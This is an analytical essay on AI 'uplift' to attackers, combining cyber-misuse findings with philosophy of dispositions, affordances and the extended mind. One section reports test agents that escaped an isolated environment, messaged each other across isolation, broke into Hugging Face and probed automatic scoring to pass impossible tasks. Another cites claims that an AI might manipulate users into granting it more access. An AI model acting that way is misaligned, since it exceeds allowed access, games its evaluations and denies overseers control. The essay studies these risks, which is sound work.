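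*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find serious software flaws overnight. By morning they had a complete, working exploit, a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. This is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Engineers at an AI company also differ from ordinary novices because they know how to program and have expert colleagues and plenty of access to the model.

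The same researchers also compared how well two models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. So a new model can greatly increase what an agent achieves without any change in the user's skill. But an agent's success rate also depends on the task, since Opus 4.6 rarely succeeded on Firefox but was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges.

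### When everyone gets the same result

Suppose that an agent succeeds at a task with probability *a*, whoever starts it. Then *p*₁(*u*) = *a* for every user, and

uplift for *u* = *a* − *p*₀(*u*).

Success with AI no longer varies between users, but uplift does, because people differ in what they can do without AI. Each extra point of unaided success now takes a point off the uplift. With invented numbers:

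| | Without AI | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% (+2 points) | 50% (+49 points) |
| Experts | 40% | 55% (+15 points) | 50% (+10 points) |

Experts gain the most percentage points from the chatbot and novices gain the most from the agent, though as a ratio novices gain more in both cases. The experts would do better to keep using the chatbot than to hand the whole job to the agent. An expert who could succeed 60 per cent of the time alone would have negative uplift from the agent, unless they knew to ignore it.

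The ranking of two models by uplift can depend on the user. In the table, the agent gives novices more uplift than the chatbot but gives experts less. Two fully autonomous agents, however, would rank the same for every user. If one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50, the first gives everybody 10 points more uplift than the second. The size of the uplift from either agent would still vary with what the person could do alone.

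The agent would also change who causes the harm. If 900 novices and 100 experts each make one attempt, the chatbot adds 33 successes, 18 of them by novices. The agent adds 451 successes, 441 of them by novices. These averages don't mean that every target faces hundreds of separate threats. If many novices aim the same agent at the same system, they may well all succeed or all fail. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) similarly writes that a defence able to stop one script kiddie will stop them all.

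The essay gives another reason to worry about a shift towards novices. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them a code of ethics. AI gives the ability to do such harm to people without that training. This is plausible, although long training also screens out people who are impulsive or obviously dangerous, and most people without it have no wish to attack anyone.

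*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence on whether skill still matters among real attackers. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and gave each a risk score based on the attacker, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. With technical skill removed from the score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score.

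Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that skill is a poor guide to how much uplift an attacker gets. But the score mostly reflects what attackers did with AI, not how much AI improved their results. If skilled and unskilled attackers do about equally well with AI, the unskilled ones have gained more. The sample also leaves out attackers who gave up early, who may be the least skilled, and those who avoided detection, who may be the most skilled.

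### What the user still supplies

An agent can succeed at the same rate for all users only if they can all give it what it needs. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, people generally still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them.

Early reports of autonomous attacks can understate the human role. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported that no human had been at the keyboard. Sysdig later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied stolen passwords, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack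 Is Discovered*.

But people don't always choose the target. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes another case from the same month, in which the operator sent a single instruction and left. When the agent got stuck, it compared other kinds of software and picked a more promising one to attack. It also accidentally exposed its own files, which is how researchers learned so much about the campaign. An experienced operator who was paying attention might have prevented the exposure.

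Money raises a user's chance of success with an agent because it buys more attempts. In one search for flaws, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times for under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If each run had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an unskilled user who could afford a thousand runs of the same agent would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

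Attackers can avoid paying for AI by stealing access to it. Anthropic describes a lone activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations, running the AI for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. But some models are hard to get, even for attackers with money. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, and a criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get an unreleased Claude model without success. Safeguards are another obstacle, though the espionage group got past them for long enough to attack its targets.

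Someone also has to judge the output, though software can do this for some tasks. Carlini and colleagues focused on a type of flaw that a program can confirm automatically, but they still paid professionals to check reports before passing them on. Judging whether an attack has achieved its purpose is harder to automate. In the ransomware case, the agent wiped the victim's database and left a ransom note with demands the victim could never meet. This was harmful but a poor way to make money, and an experienced extortionist might have stopped the agent.

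Users need less persistence when an agent can carry on with tedious work without them. Anthropic describes a group whose agents kept collecting information and looking for flaws while their operators were away. Physical work is a bigger barrier in other fields. The novices in the biology trial, for example, had to keep cells alive at a laboratory bench, which an agent that can break into a network can't do for them.

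These requirements can undo the shift towards novices, just as safeguards can. If only 10 per cent of novices but 80 per cent of experts have everything the agent needs, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 points for novices and 0.8 × 10 = 8 points for experts. With these gains, experts gain more on average only if they are more than about five times as likely as novices to have everything the agent needs.

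### Is it enough to test the model?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety testing relies too much on fixed benchmarks and experts probing models for weaknesses, and should instead measure what people can do with a model. Agents weaken that argument, because if an agent succeeds at the same rate for everyone, evaluators can measure that rate without recruiting users. They still need to know how often people succeed without AI, but for novices attempting a hard task, that rate is close to zero. In the example, treating the agent's 50 per cent success rate as the uplift would overstate it by 1 percentage point for novices and 40 for experts.

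The main objection is that these attacks still require human skill, but for different work. The espionage group's strength was the software it built around Claude, which let the AI link the stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used a similar range of techniques to many medium-risk attackers. They expect the ability to build such software to distinguish the most dangerous attackers in future. When a company tests a model "alone", its skilled staff supply that software, along with the budget and a clearly defined task.

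But according to Anthropic, anyone can now download software that does much of what the espionage group's software did. Once an expert has built a skill into public software, other users no longer need that skill, and the model's own score becomes a better guide to what they could do. Stolen passwords, access to a restricted model and a way to sell stolen data are harder to share widely.

Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases only partly support this. One operation appears to be the work of a well-known Russian espionage group. Another included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company. The lone activist is a better example, but nobody knows what that person could have done without AI. Anthropic also notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

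Evaluators who test an agent alone therefore learn more from its failure than from its success, at least about novices. If a well-funded team of experts can't get an agent to complete an attack, a novice with the same agent probably can't either. If the agent succeeds, evaluators still need to find out how many people could get the same result and whether the attack would work against a real organisation. RAND's practice systems, for example, had nobody defending them. A failure is less reassuring about experts, who may achieve more with a model than the model can alone.

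Evaluators could test the assumption that a user's skill makes little difference by giving the same agent to novices and experts, with the interface and budget each group would have in practice. If both groups succeeded about as often as the agent does alone, there would be little reason to repeat the trial for every new model.

### A break-in that nobody asked for

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no one had told them to or wanted them to. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of the systems that run the platform. OpenAI describes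 this as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. METR relied heavily on AI to read the enormous records and missed a small part of the activity.

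OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. It detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

Nobody was trying to break into Hugging Face, so there was no one for the models to uplift. OpenAI's tests surely made the break-in much more likely, which is a causal effect of the kind Holland described, but this was an increase in the risk of an accident, not in anyone's ability. A trial that gave the models to some people and withheld them from others could have found no uplift and still missed this danger.

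METR found that the agents reached goals together that they couldn't have reached separately, so a researcher could treat the agents themselves as the users and compare agents that can communicate with agents that can't. That would measure how much agents gain from one another, which may be important, but not how much people gain from access to AI.

The break-in still depended on people's decisions, but it didn't require them to have hacking skill or to intend it. OpenAI's staff set the tasks, paid for the computing and turned off the safeguards. In late June, after an alert about earlier activity by agents in the same kind of test, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the same models might have done no harm with a more cautious operator.

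## Stairs, keys and guns: philosophical accounts of properties that depend on a user

If a locksmith changes the lock on a front door, the old key no longer opens it, even though the key hasn't changed. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick used this example in 2003 to argue that what an object can do sometimes depends on things outside it. People who call uplift relational are making a similar claim about AI models, and philosophers have long argued about what such claims mean.

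### Keys and locks

A disposition is a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition because a fragile glass would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. An object's property is intrinsic if every perfect duplicate of the object has it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings, and extrinsic if a duplicate could lack it. A key's mass is intrinsic, but being five metres from a door is extrinsic because an identical key could be somewhere else.

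Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, lists three philosophers who held that all dispositions are intrinsic: Mark Johnston, George Molnar and David Lewis. That seems right for fragility, since two identical glasses should be equally fragile. McKitrick offered six counterexamples, including a key's power to open a front door. This looks like an ordinary disposition, because the door would open if someone put the key in and turned it. But if a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power without changing itself, so the power must have been extrinsic.

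One reply is that the key still has its only real power, which is to open locks of a certain shape. On this view, "the power to open the front door" described that power by its circumstances, and the description stopped fitting when the circumstances changed. Park defends a rival definition of dispositions partly because it is simpler, and partly because an object seems to keep its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. The second reason is convincing for a glass but less so for a key's power to open the front door, since a world containing only a key has no front door.

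Both sides agree about what happens to the key and the lock but disagree about which property the words refer to. For uplift, the useful question is which statements about a model could become false without the model changing. Average uplift is like the power to open the front door. In the invented example near the start, model A's average fell by about two thirds when most users were experts instead of novices. Uplift for novices is more like the power to open locks of a certain shape, because it stays the same when the mix of users changes.

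But even uplift for novices can change when neither the model nor the novices do. Model A raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. If a better search engine let them reach 15 per cent without AI, and they still reached 25 per cent with Model A, the uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 10. A property of the model that search engines can't alter would have to leave out the comparison with a control group, so it would not be uplift.

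Lewis's own work suggests a compromise. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) he discussed C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are disposed to respond to each other and produce the response jointly. A key is disposed to turn a lock of a certain shape, and the lock is disposed to turn with a key of that shape. Similarly, a model might be disposed to help people with certain skills, and those people might be disposed to make good use of such a model. All dispositions can then be intrinsic even though uplift takes both a model and a user.

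### Capabilities behind a filter

Some objects have dispositions that their surroundings prevent them from showing. A glass wrapped in thick packing material won't break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes two views of this case. On the first, the glass is still fragile and the packing "masks" its fragility. On the second, the wrapped glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. The second view makes the disposition to break when struck extrinsic, because an identical glass without packing would have it.

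Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea of masking to AI. They take "the model" to be only its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, content filters and other software as background conditions. A perfect filter that blocked every harmful answer would mask the model's ability to produce such answers, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. The model would keep the ability in general but lack it as deployed.

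Their definition is roughly that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Suppose someone tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34. The answer is right, but the model wasn't trying to add, because it would also have answered 57 to 24 plus 34.

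The phrase "some set of background conditions" in Harding and Sharadin's definition means that a model has a general ability even if only an unusually good prompt brings it out. In Kevin Esvelt's experiment, for example, the same model scored far higher when someone who already understood the biological threat wrote the prompts than when the biologists did. By this definition, the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, but the biologists' uplift depends on their own lower score and on what they would have scored without the model.

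A model may also provide uplift on a task it can't do itself. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself. They leave open when a model's ability implies an ability in its users. Trials answer that question for particular groups of users, but there is no general answer yet.

Their account also affects how models should be ranked. Since different models respond best to different prompts, Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to test each one under the conditions that suit it best. The HELM benchmark instead used the same prompts for every model, and its developers argued that prompts were a kind of user behaviour. Tailored prompts show what the models can do, while shared prompts show what people would get if they didn't adapt their prompts to the model. But people do adapt, as the image experiment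 by Jahani and colleagues showed.

### Stairs and legs

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible for a particular actor. A low stool affords sitting to a child but may be useless to a tall adult with bad knees. In 1984 William Warren quantified the idea by studying which stairs people thought they could climb on two legs.

Tall people thought they could climb higher steps than short people did, but the limit was about the same fraction of leg length for both. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) give the critical ratio as 0.88:

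highest climbable step = 0.88 × leg length.

According to OUHSC's *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma, Warren calculated leg length by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. He also found that climbing took the least energy when steps were about a quarter of leg length. For two invented people, this gives:

| | Standing height | Sitting height | Leg length | Highest climbable step | Most efficient step |
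|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall person | 190 cm | 98 cm | 92 cm | 81 cm | 23 cm |
| Short person | 160 cm | 85 cm | 75 cm | 66 cm | 19 cm |

A 70 cm step is therefore climbable for the tall person and not for the short one. The question of whether the step is climbable only makes sense for a particular person, but the answer is objective and can be worked out with a tape measure.

The two right-hand columns also show the difference between the size claim and the ranking claim. If we rank steps by whether people can climb them at all, the order never reverses, because anyone who can manage a higher step can manage a lower one. If we rank them by efficiency, the order does reverse, because the tall person climbs more efficiently on 23 cm steps and the short person on 19 cm steps. Whether a relational property allows a single ranking therefore depends on which property it is.

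The ratio of 0.88 does not hold for everyone. Leg length predicts the limit less well for older adults, whose leg strength also matters, and a later experiment using projected images found no difference between the judgements of tall and short males. Franchak and Adolph (2014) also complain that researchers have defined the critical point in so many ways that it is hard to compare their studies. Some use the highest step a person can ever manage, but a person might manage a step near the limit on some attempts and not others. Uplift researchers face the same difficulty when they decide what counts as success.

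Nobody has found an equivalent of leg length for AI users. The best predictors so far, such as theory of mind and the ability to draw out and check answers, don't come close to giving a fixed ratio. If researchers found such a measure, they could estimate a person's uplift by measuring the person and the model separately, much as they can now judge whether someone can climb a staircase without watching them try.

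### Whose property is an affordance?

Psychologists who accept Warren's results still disagree about what kind of property climbability is. Michael Turvey (1992) treated affordances as dispositions of the environment, each matched by a disposition of the animal that could act on it. On his view, a step is climbable by people with long enough legs even when nobody is near it. Anthony Chemero (2003) thought an affordance was a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its surroundings. Climbability would then be like being taller than someone, which isn't a property of either person alone.

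One of Chemero's reasons was that abilities can fail. Sugar always dissolves in water under the right conditions, but a person who can climb a step may still trip on it. This fits uplift, since a skilled user doesn't succeed every time. Turvey could answer that some dispositions work by chance too. A radioactive atom is disposed to decay but may not decay this year.

The disagreement makes little difference to a trial, which would record the same successes and failures on either view, but it affects how someone might report the results. Someone who agreed with Turvey might report how much the model helps each kind of user as a fact about the model, while someone who agreed with Chemero might report it as a fact about the model and that group of users. The two reports could contain the same numbers, and would mislead a reader only if they left out the groups.

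Uplift may also depend on the environment, as well as on the model and the user. Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a logic of affordances*, define an affordance as a relation among an actor, an object and their environment. One of their examples is crossing a road, which is safe if the gap between cars lasts longer than the pedestrian needs. If crossing takes one person six seconds and another ten, an eight-second gap is safe for only the first. Faster traffic would shorten the gap without changing either person. Similarly, an AI agent that breaks into one of RAND's undefended practice systems might fail against a company whose staff are watching, even with the same user.

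### For whom and under what circumstances

The sociologist Jenny Davis replaced the question of what a technology affords with two more precise ones: how it affords something, and for whom and under what circumstances. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, including Davis, explain her answers in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). A technology can request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or simply allow an action, and people can work around all of these except a demand or a refusal. Whether a person can act depends on perception (whether they notice the possibility), dexterity (whether they have the skill) and legitimacy (whether their society or institution supports it).

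In Davis's sense, the models that turned down requests in RAND's hacking trial mostly only discouraged them, because users could keep asking. A report that a model "refuses dangerous requests" therefore needs to include how persistent the user was.

Davis's conditions also separate problems that a single measure of user skill would combine. Some of the novices in the Active Site laboratory trial who never uploaded a photograph may not have realised it could help (perception). Patients who left out important symptoms needed practice at describing them (dexterity). A biologist whom Anthropic hasn't approved to use Mythos lacks institutional permission, however good their prompts are (legitimacy). A training course might solve the first two problems but not the third.

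Coggins and colleagues applied the scheme to a policy document instead of a model: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which set out how the company would handle dangerous capabilities. They found that it requested systematic evaluation of only a small minority of the AI risks in a list compiled at MIT, and demanded evaluation of none. It also allowed OpenAI's chief executive to reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers. The document therefore gave very different powers to different people, which a summary of its promises would not show. The finding that it demanded nothing is less informative. Coggins and colleagues observe that the framework is only a PDF file, and by that standard hardly any voluntary policy could demand anything.

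### Guns and what people aim at

*On Guns and other Devices*, from Simon Fraser University, uses the American gun lobby's slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" to illustrate the view that technologies are neutral and that only who uses them and why matters. The opposing view is that technologies shape our values and way of life, so a society where guns circulate freely is a different kind of place from one where they don't.

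The French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour argued that a person holding a gun is a new actor, different from the same person without it, and that the gun is also different once it is out of the drawer. He thought it was a mistake to pick either one as the killer. Someone who meant only to hurt an opponent may, with a gun in hand, end up wanting to kill. This goes further than the key example, because the gun can change what its owner is trying to do.

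The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed this idea into an account of technological mediation, or how tools shape the way people see the world and act in it. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which can reveal a possible abnormality months before birth. Parents may then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and even declining the scan becomes a choice. The scan creates these new decisions, so it does more than make parents better at something they were already trying to do.

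A little algebra separates this effect from uplift. Let *q*₀ be the chance that a person attempts some harmful act without the tool and *q*₁ the chance that they attempt it with the tool. As before, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds. The tool then changes the overall chance of harm by

*q*₁*p*₁ − *q*₀*p*₀ = *q*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*p*₁.

The first term on the right is uplift multiplied by the share of people who would have tried anyway. The second is the effect of mediation on whether people try. Suppose a tool raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, and the share of people who try from 1 to 2 per cent. The overall chance of harm then rises from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. Uplift accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that increase, and the rise in the share of people who try accounts for the other 0.2.

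The weapons-planning trials could measure only the uplift, because the organisers supplied the aim. Some evidence from harmless work suggests that AI changes what people attempt. METR described programmers taking on tasks they would never have done by hand. It doesn't follow that AI makes anyone more inclined to do harm. A chatbot that responded well to an angry person might lower *q*₁ below *q*₀.

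The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that tools are neutral. He thinks values are things that motivate people to act, and that no examination of an object could identify a value in it. He attributes purposes to designers, not to the objects they design. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* objects that guns are much more biased towards killing than pillows are, even though people have used pillows to smother others. Pitt could accept the comparison, because being effective at killing is different from having a value.

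Santa Clara University's *time to re think a bad slogan* offers a better challenge. It accepts that people do the killing but adds that guns can habituate them to it. Having a gun can interact with a person's emotions and values and incline them to act in certain ways. Pitt could still reply that the inclination belongs to the person. He may be right, but then his neutrality thesis is compatible with a large difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀. The thesis may help us decide whom to blame for a shooting or a cyberattack, but we can't use it to work out how many there would have been without the tool.

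### The part that developers control

A regulator could accept all of this and still think that the model is the right thing to rank and regulate. A key opens a door only if it fits the lock, but it fits because of its shape. Similarly, if the users, the interface and the search engine stay the same, any difference in uplift between two models must come from the models. Developers can also change a model before its release, but they can't change the people who will use it.

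Regulators often classify things by relational properties. Toxicity, for example, depends on the animal as well as the chemical, since an amount of chocolate that a person would enjoy can kill a dog. Regulators still classify chemicals by how poisonous they are, commonly by testing them on a standard animal. For AI, a regulator could choose a standard group of users, test every model on that group and set limits based on the results. This is a good argument for regulating models, but not for leaving users out, because the standard group is part of the test.

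The argument for ranking models without users is weaker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents what a malicious user can do with AI as a function of three things:

*C*(user with AI) = *f*(*C*(user), *C*(AI), *X*),

where *C* stands for capability and *X* for outside access, such as tools. If *C*(AI) is a single number and *f* always rises with it, a regulator can safely rank models by that number alone, as on the simplest fixed-ceiling view.

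The ranking can reverse if a model's capability takes more than one number to describe. A developer could score the invented models A and B on clear explanation (A's strength) and technical depth (B's strength) without involving any users, because the models' intrinsic features determine both scores. But to combine the scores into one ranking, the developer has to decide how much each matters, and that depends on the user, since clear explanation matters more to novices than to experts.

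The scores also may not measure anything inside a model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account of testing, on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. The paper considers this too demanding for language models, because anyone defending it would have to show that capabilities correspond to real causal structures in the model. A comparison with fragility suggests why this could be hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some objects are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Two models might likewise give novices the same uplift for different internal reasons. This weakens the case for regulation only slightly, since a regulator can limit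 what a model does without knowing how it does it.

The point about control is right, but developers control the interface, the filters and who gets access as well as the model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin think the boundary of a model is largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting anything that stays fixed across all evaluations as part of it. A regulator could therefore treat a filter as part of the model if every customer had to go through it. That would be a mistake if some customers could get the model without the filter, or if thieves could steal the model's parameters.

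*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar proposal about AI systems escaping human control, with the AI as the actor. It defines affordances as the resources and opportunities available to an AI system for affecting the world. It accepts that a system's capabilities have an absolute limit, as on the fixed-ceiling view, but argues that how close the system gets to that limit depends partly on its affordances. Before granting an affordance, a developer or customer should ask whether the task needs it, and then keep the system's permissions narrow. For example, an agent that only has to summarise documents may not need to send emails. Narrow permissions limit what the system can do without making it less capable, just as locking a staircase keeps people off the roof without changing their ability to climb.

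Other changes are outside a developer's control. Someone may publish a jailbreak or better software for running agents, and users may improve with practice. Any of these could make last year's measurement of uplift too low, even if the model hasn't changed. A regulator who relies on tests of the model would therefore need to repeat them when the model's circumstances change, as well as when the developer releases a new version. According to the *Loss of Control Playbook*, a sufficiently advanced AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances. Such a system, unlike a key or a staircase, could cause some of the changes in its own circumstances.

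## A notebook and a ship's bridge: whether the pair has the capability

Two movers can carry a piano upstairs that neither could carry alone, so it is natural to say that the pair can carry it. Whether someone can climb a step depends on the length of their legs, but nobody thinks the person and the staircase do the climbing together.

The trials give good evidence that how much a model helps depends on who uses it. A stronger claim is that the user and the model together form a unit, and that this unit has the capability. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. A drug's effect depends on the patient, for example, but the patient recovers, not the patient and the pill. Uplift could work the same way, or the capability could belong to the pair. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about the stronger claim since the 1990s, mostly using examples much simpler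 than AI.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known example comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If they are right, part of Otto's mind is outside his head.

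This rests on the parity principle, which holds that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking inside the head, we should call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. A brain implant that rotated shapes just as quickly would surely count as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude the button.

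Clark and Chalmers don't think every useful object qualifies. Otto's notebook meets four conditions. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically believes what he reads, and he wrote it there because he had already accepted it. They aren't sure the fourth condition is necessary. A tourist who checks a guidebook once doesn't meet the conditions. In 1998 they thought the internet would usually fail too, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

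Meeting these conditions is different from getting uplift. The tourist's guidebook may raise the chance of finding the museum as much as Otto's notebook does, but only the notebook is a candidate for part of someone's mind. The reverse can happen too. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) imagine that Inga uses a notebook just as Otto does, although she could have remembered the address. They see little reason to deny that the notebook extends her mind, but it gives her no uplift because she would have found the museum without it. So a trial can't show by itself that a user and a model form a single thinking system, even if it measures a large uplift.

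### Fixing a ship's position

Otto's extended mind still belongs to one person. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins drew the boundary around a group: he studied the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship and treated the whole team as a computing system. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that extended-mind theory is about what belongs to one person's cognitive system, while the study of distributed cognition is about how people and tools share the work.

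Near land, the team fixes the ship's position about every three minutes:

1. The plotter, who keeps the chart, chooses three landmarks.
2. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight the landmarks through a device with a compass scale. At an agreed moment, they read off the direction of each one.
3. They report the numbers over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
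4. The plotter sets each direction on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the matching landmark.
5. The three lines form a small triangle, which the plotter takes as the ship's position.
6. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the plotter can compare with the depth on the chart.

Two lines are enough to fix a position, and the third helps to reveal mistakes. A one-degree error in reading the direction of a landmark two nautical miles away moves its line by about 65 metres and usually makes the triangle formed by the three lines bigger.

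Nobody on the team does the whole job of locating the ship. The sailors at the sights can report correct bearings without knowing where the ship is, and the plotter can work out its position without looking out of the window. Hutchins concluded that a group's cognitive abilities depend on how it is organised, so they can't be predicted from its members' abilities alone. His computer simulations of communicating groups also suggested that more communication isn't always better.

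The stronger claim is easier to accept here than in Otto's case, because a team can have a capability without having a mind. We can say that the crew can fix the ship's position, just as we say that movers can carry a piano, without deciding whether the crew as a group believes anything.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa ask, "Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4?" Clark's answer, they say, is that the pencil was coupled to a mathematician. They think this shows what is wrong with the extended mind thesis. Two things are coupled when they interact closely, but that doesn't make one part of the other. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, without being part of the muscles.

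Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process counts as part of thinking depends on what kind of process it is. They propose that thinking must involve representations that don't get their meaning from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, whereas his brain states, they argue, get theirs in some other way. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, they treat it as fairly uncontroversial that minds could extend beyond the head and dispute only whether they actually do.

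Clark replies to Adams and Aizawa that a single cell in a monkey's visual system doesn't think there is a spiral in front of the monkey, but is still part of the system that sees the spiral. Pencils and notebooks don't have to think either to be part of a larger cognitive system. Clark says he appealed to coupling to explain when an object becomes part of such a system, and that only some kinds of coupling are close enough.

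The disagreement depends partly on the distinction between an extended cognitive system and extended cognition, a distinction Shapiro (2009) highlights in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*. A computer system can include a power cable even though the cable doesn't compute anything. Likewise, a model could be part of a system that can write a chemistry plan, even if nothing in the model counts as the user's thinking.

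For capability claims, the system is what matters, so the pencil objection doesn't refute the claim that the pair has the capability. But it does mean we can't conclude that people and their chatbots form a unit just because people rely on them all day.

### Depending on a tool without including it

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert argues that the evidence may show only that thinking is embedded, meaning that it depends heavily on things outside the body without including them. A historian needs to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. If the embedded and extended accounts explain the evidence equally well, Rupert prefers the embedded one because it changes less of what we already believe.

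He also objects that the first three conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose Otto can always phone directory enquiries and trusts the operator. Otto would already believe every listed phone number, including those of people he has never heard of. The fourth condition avoids this absurd result, since Otto never accepted those numbers. But it gives a special role to what has passed through Otto's consciousness, which brings back the boundary the theory was supposed to remove.

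Chatbots strengthen Rupert's objection because they supply far more than phone numbers. Without the fourth condition, a user who trusts a chatbot would already believe its answers to an enormous number of questions the user had never considered.

The embedded account also fits the definition of uplift better, because uplift compares what a person can do with the model and without it. The pair can't be compared this way, because without the model it is no longer the same pair. So people who say that the pair has the capability must be talking about its total performance, not uplift.

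### Three ways of using a chatbot

How well a chatbot meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions depends on how someone uses it:

| | Consulted routinely | Easy to reach | Believed automatically | Accepted earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-term user with stored notes | Often | Yes | Sometimes | Notes perhaps, new answers no |
| Novice in a one-day trial | Only that day | Only that day | Often not | No |
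| Person who only launches an agent | No | Yes | Perhaps, without reading the output | No |

The long-term user is the best candidate. Suppose a programmer has used the same chatbot every day for a year, and their account stores notes about past projects and decisions. Notes that the programmer wrote or approved are much like the entries in Otto's notebook, while a new answer from the chatbot is more like a call to directory enquiries.

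What counts as the user's partner also matters. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. On that view, two long-term users of the same model have different partners, and an evaluator who opens a new account talks to neither partner.

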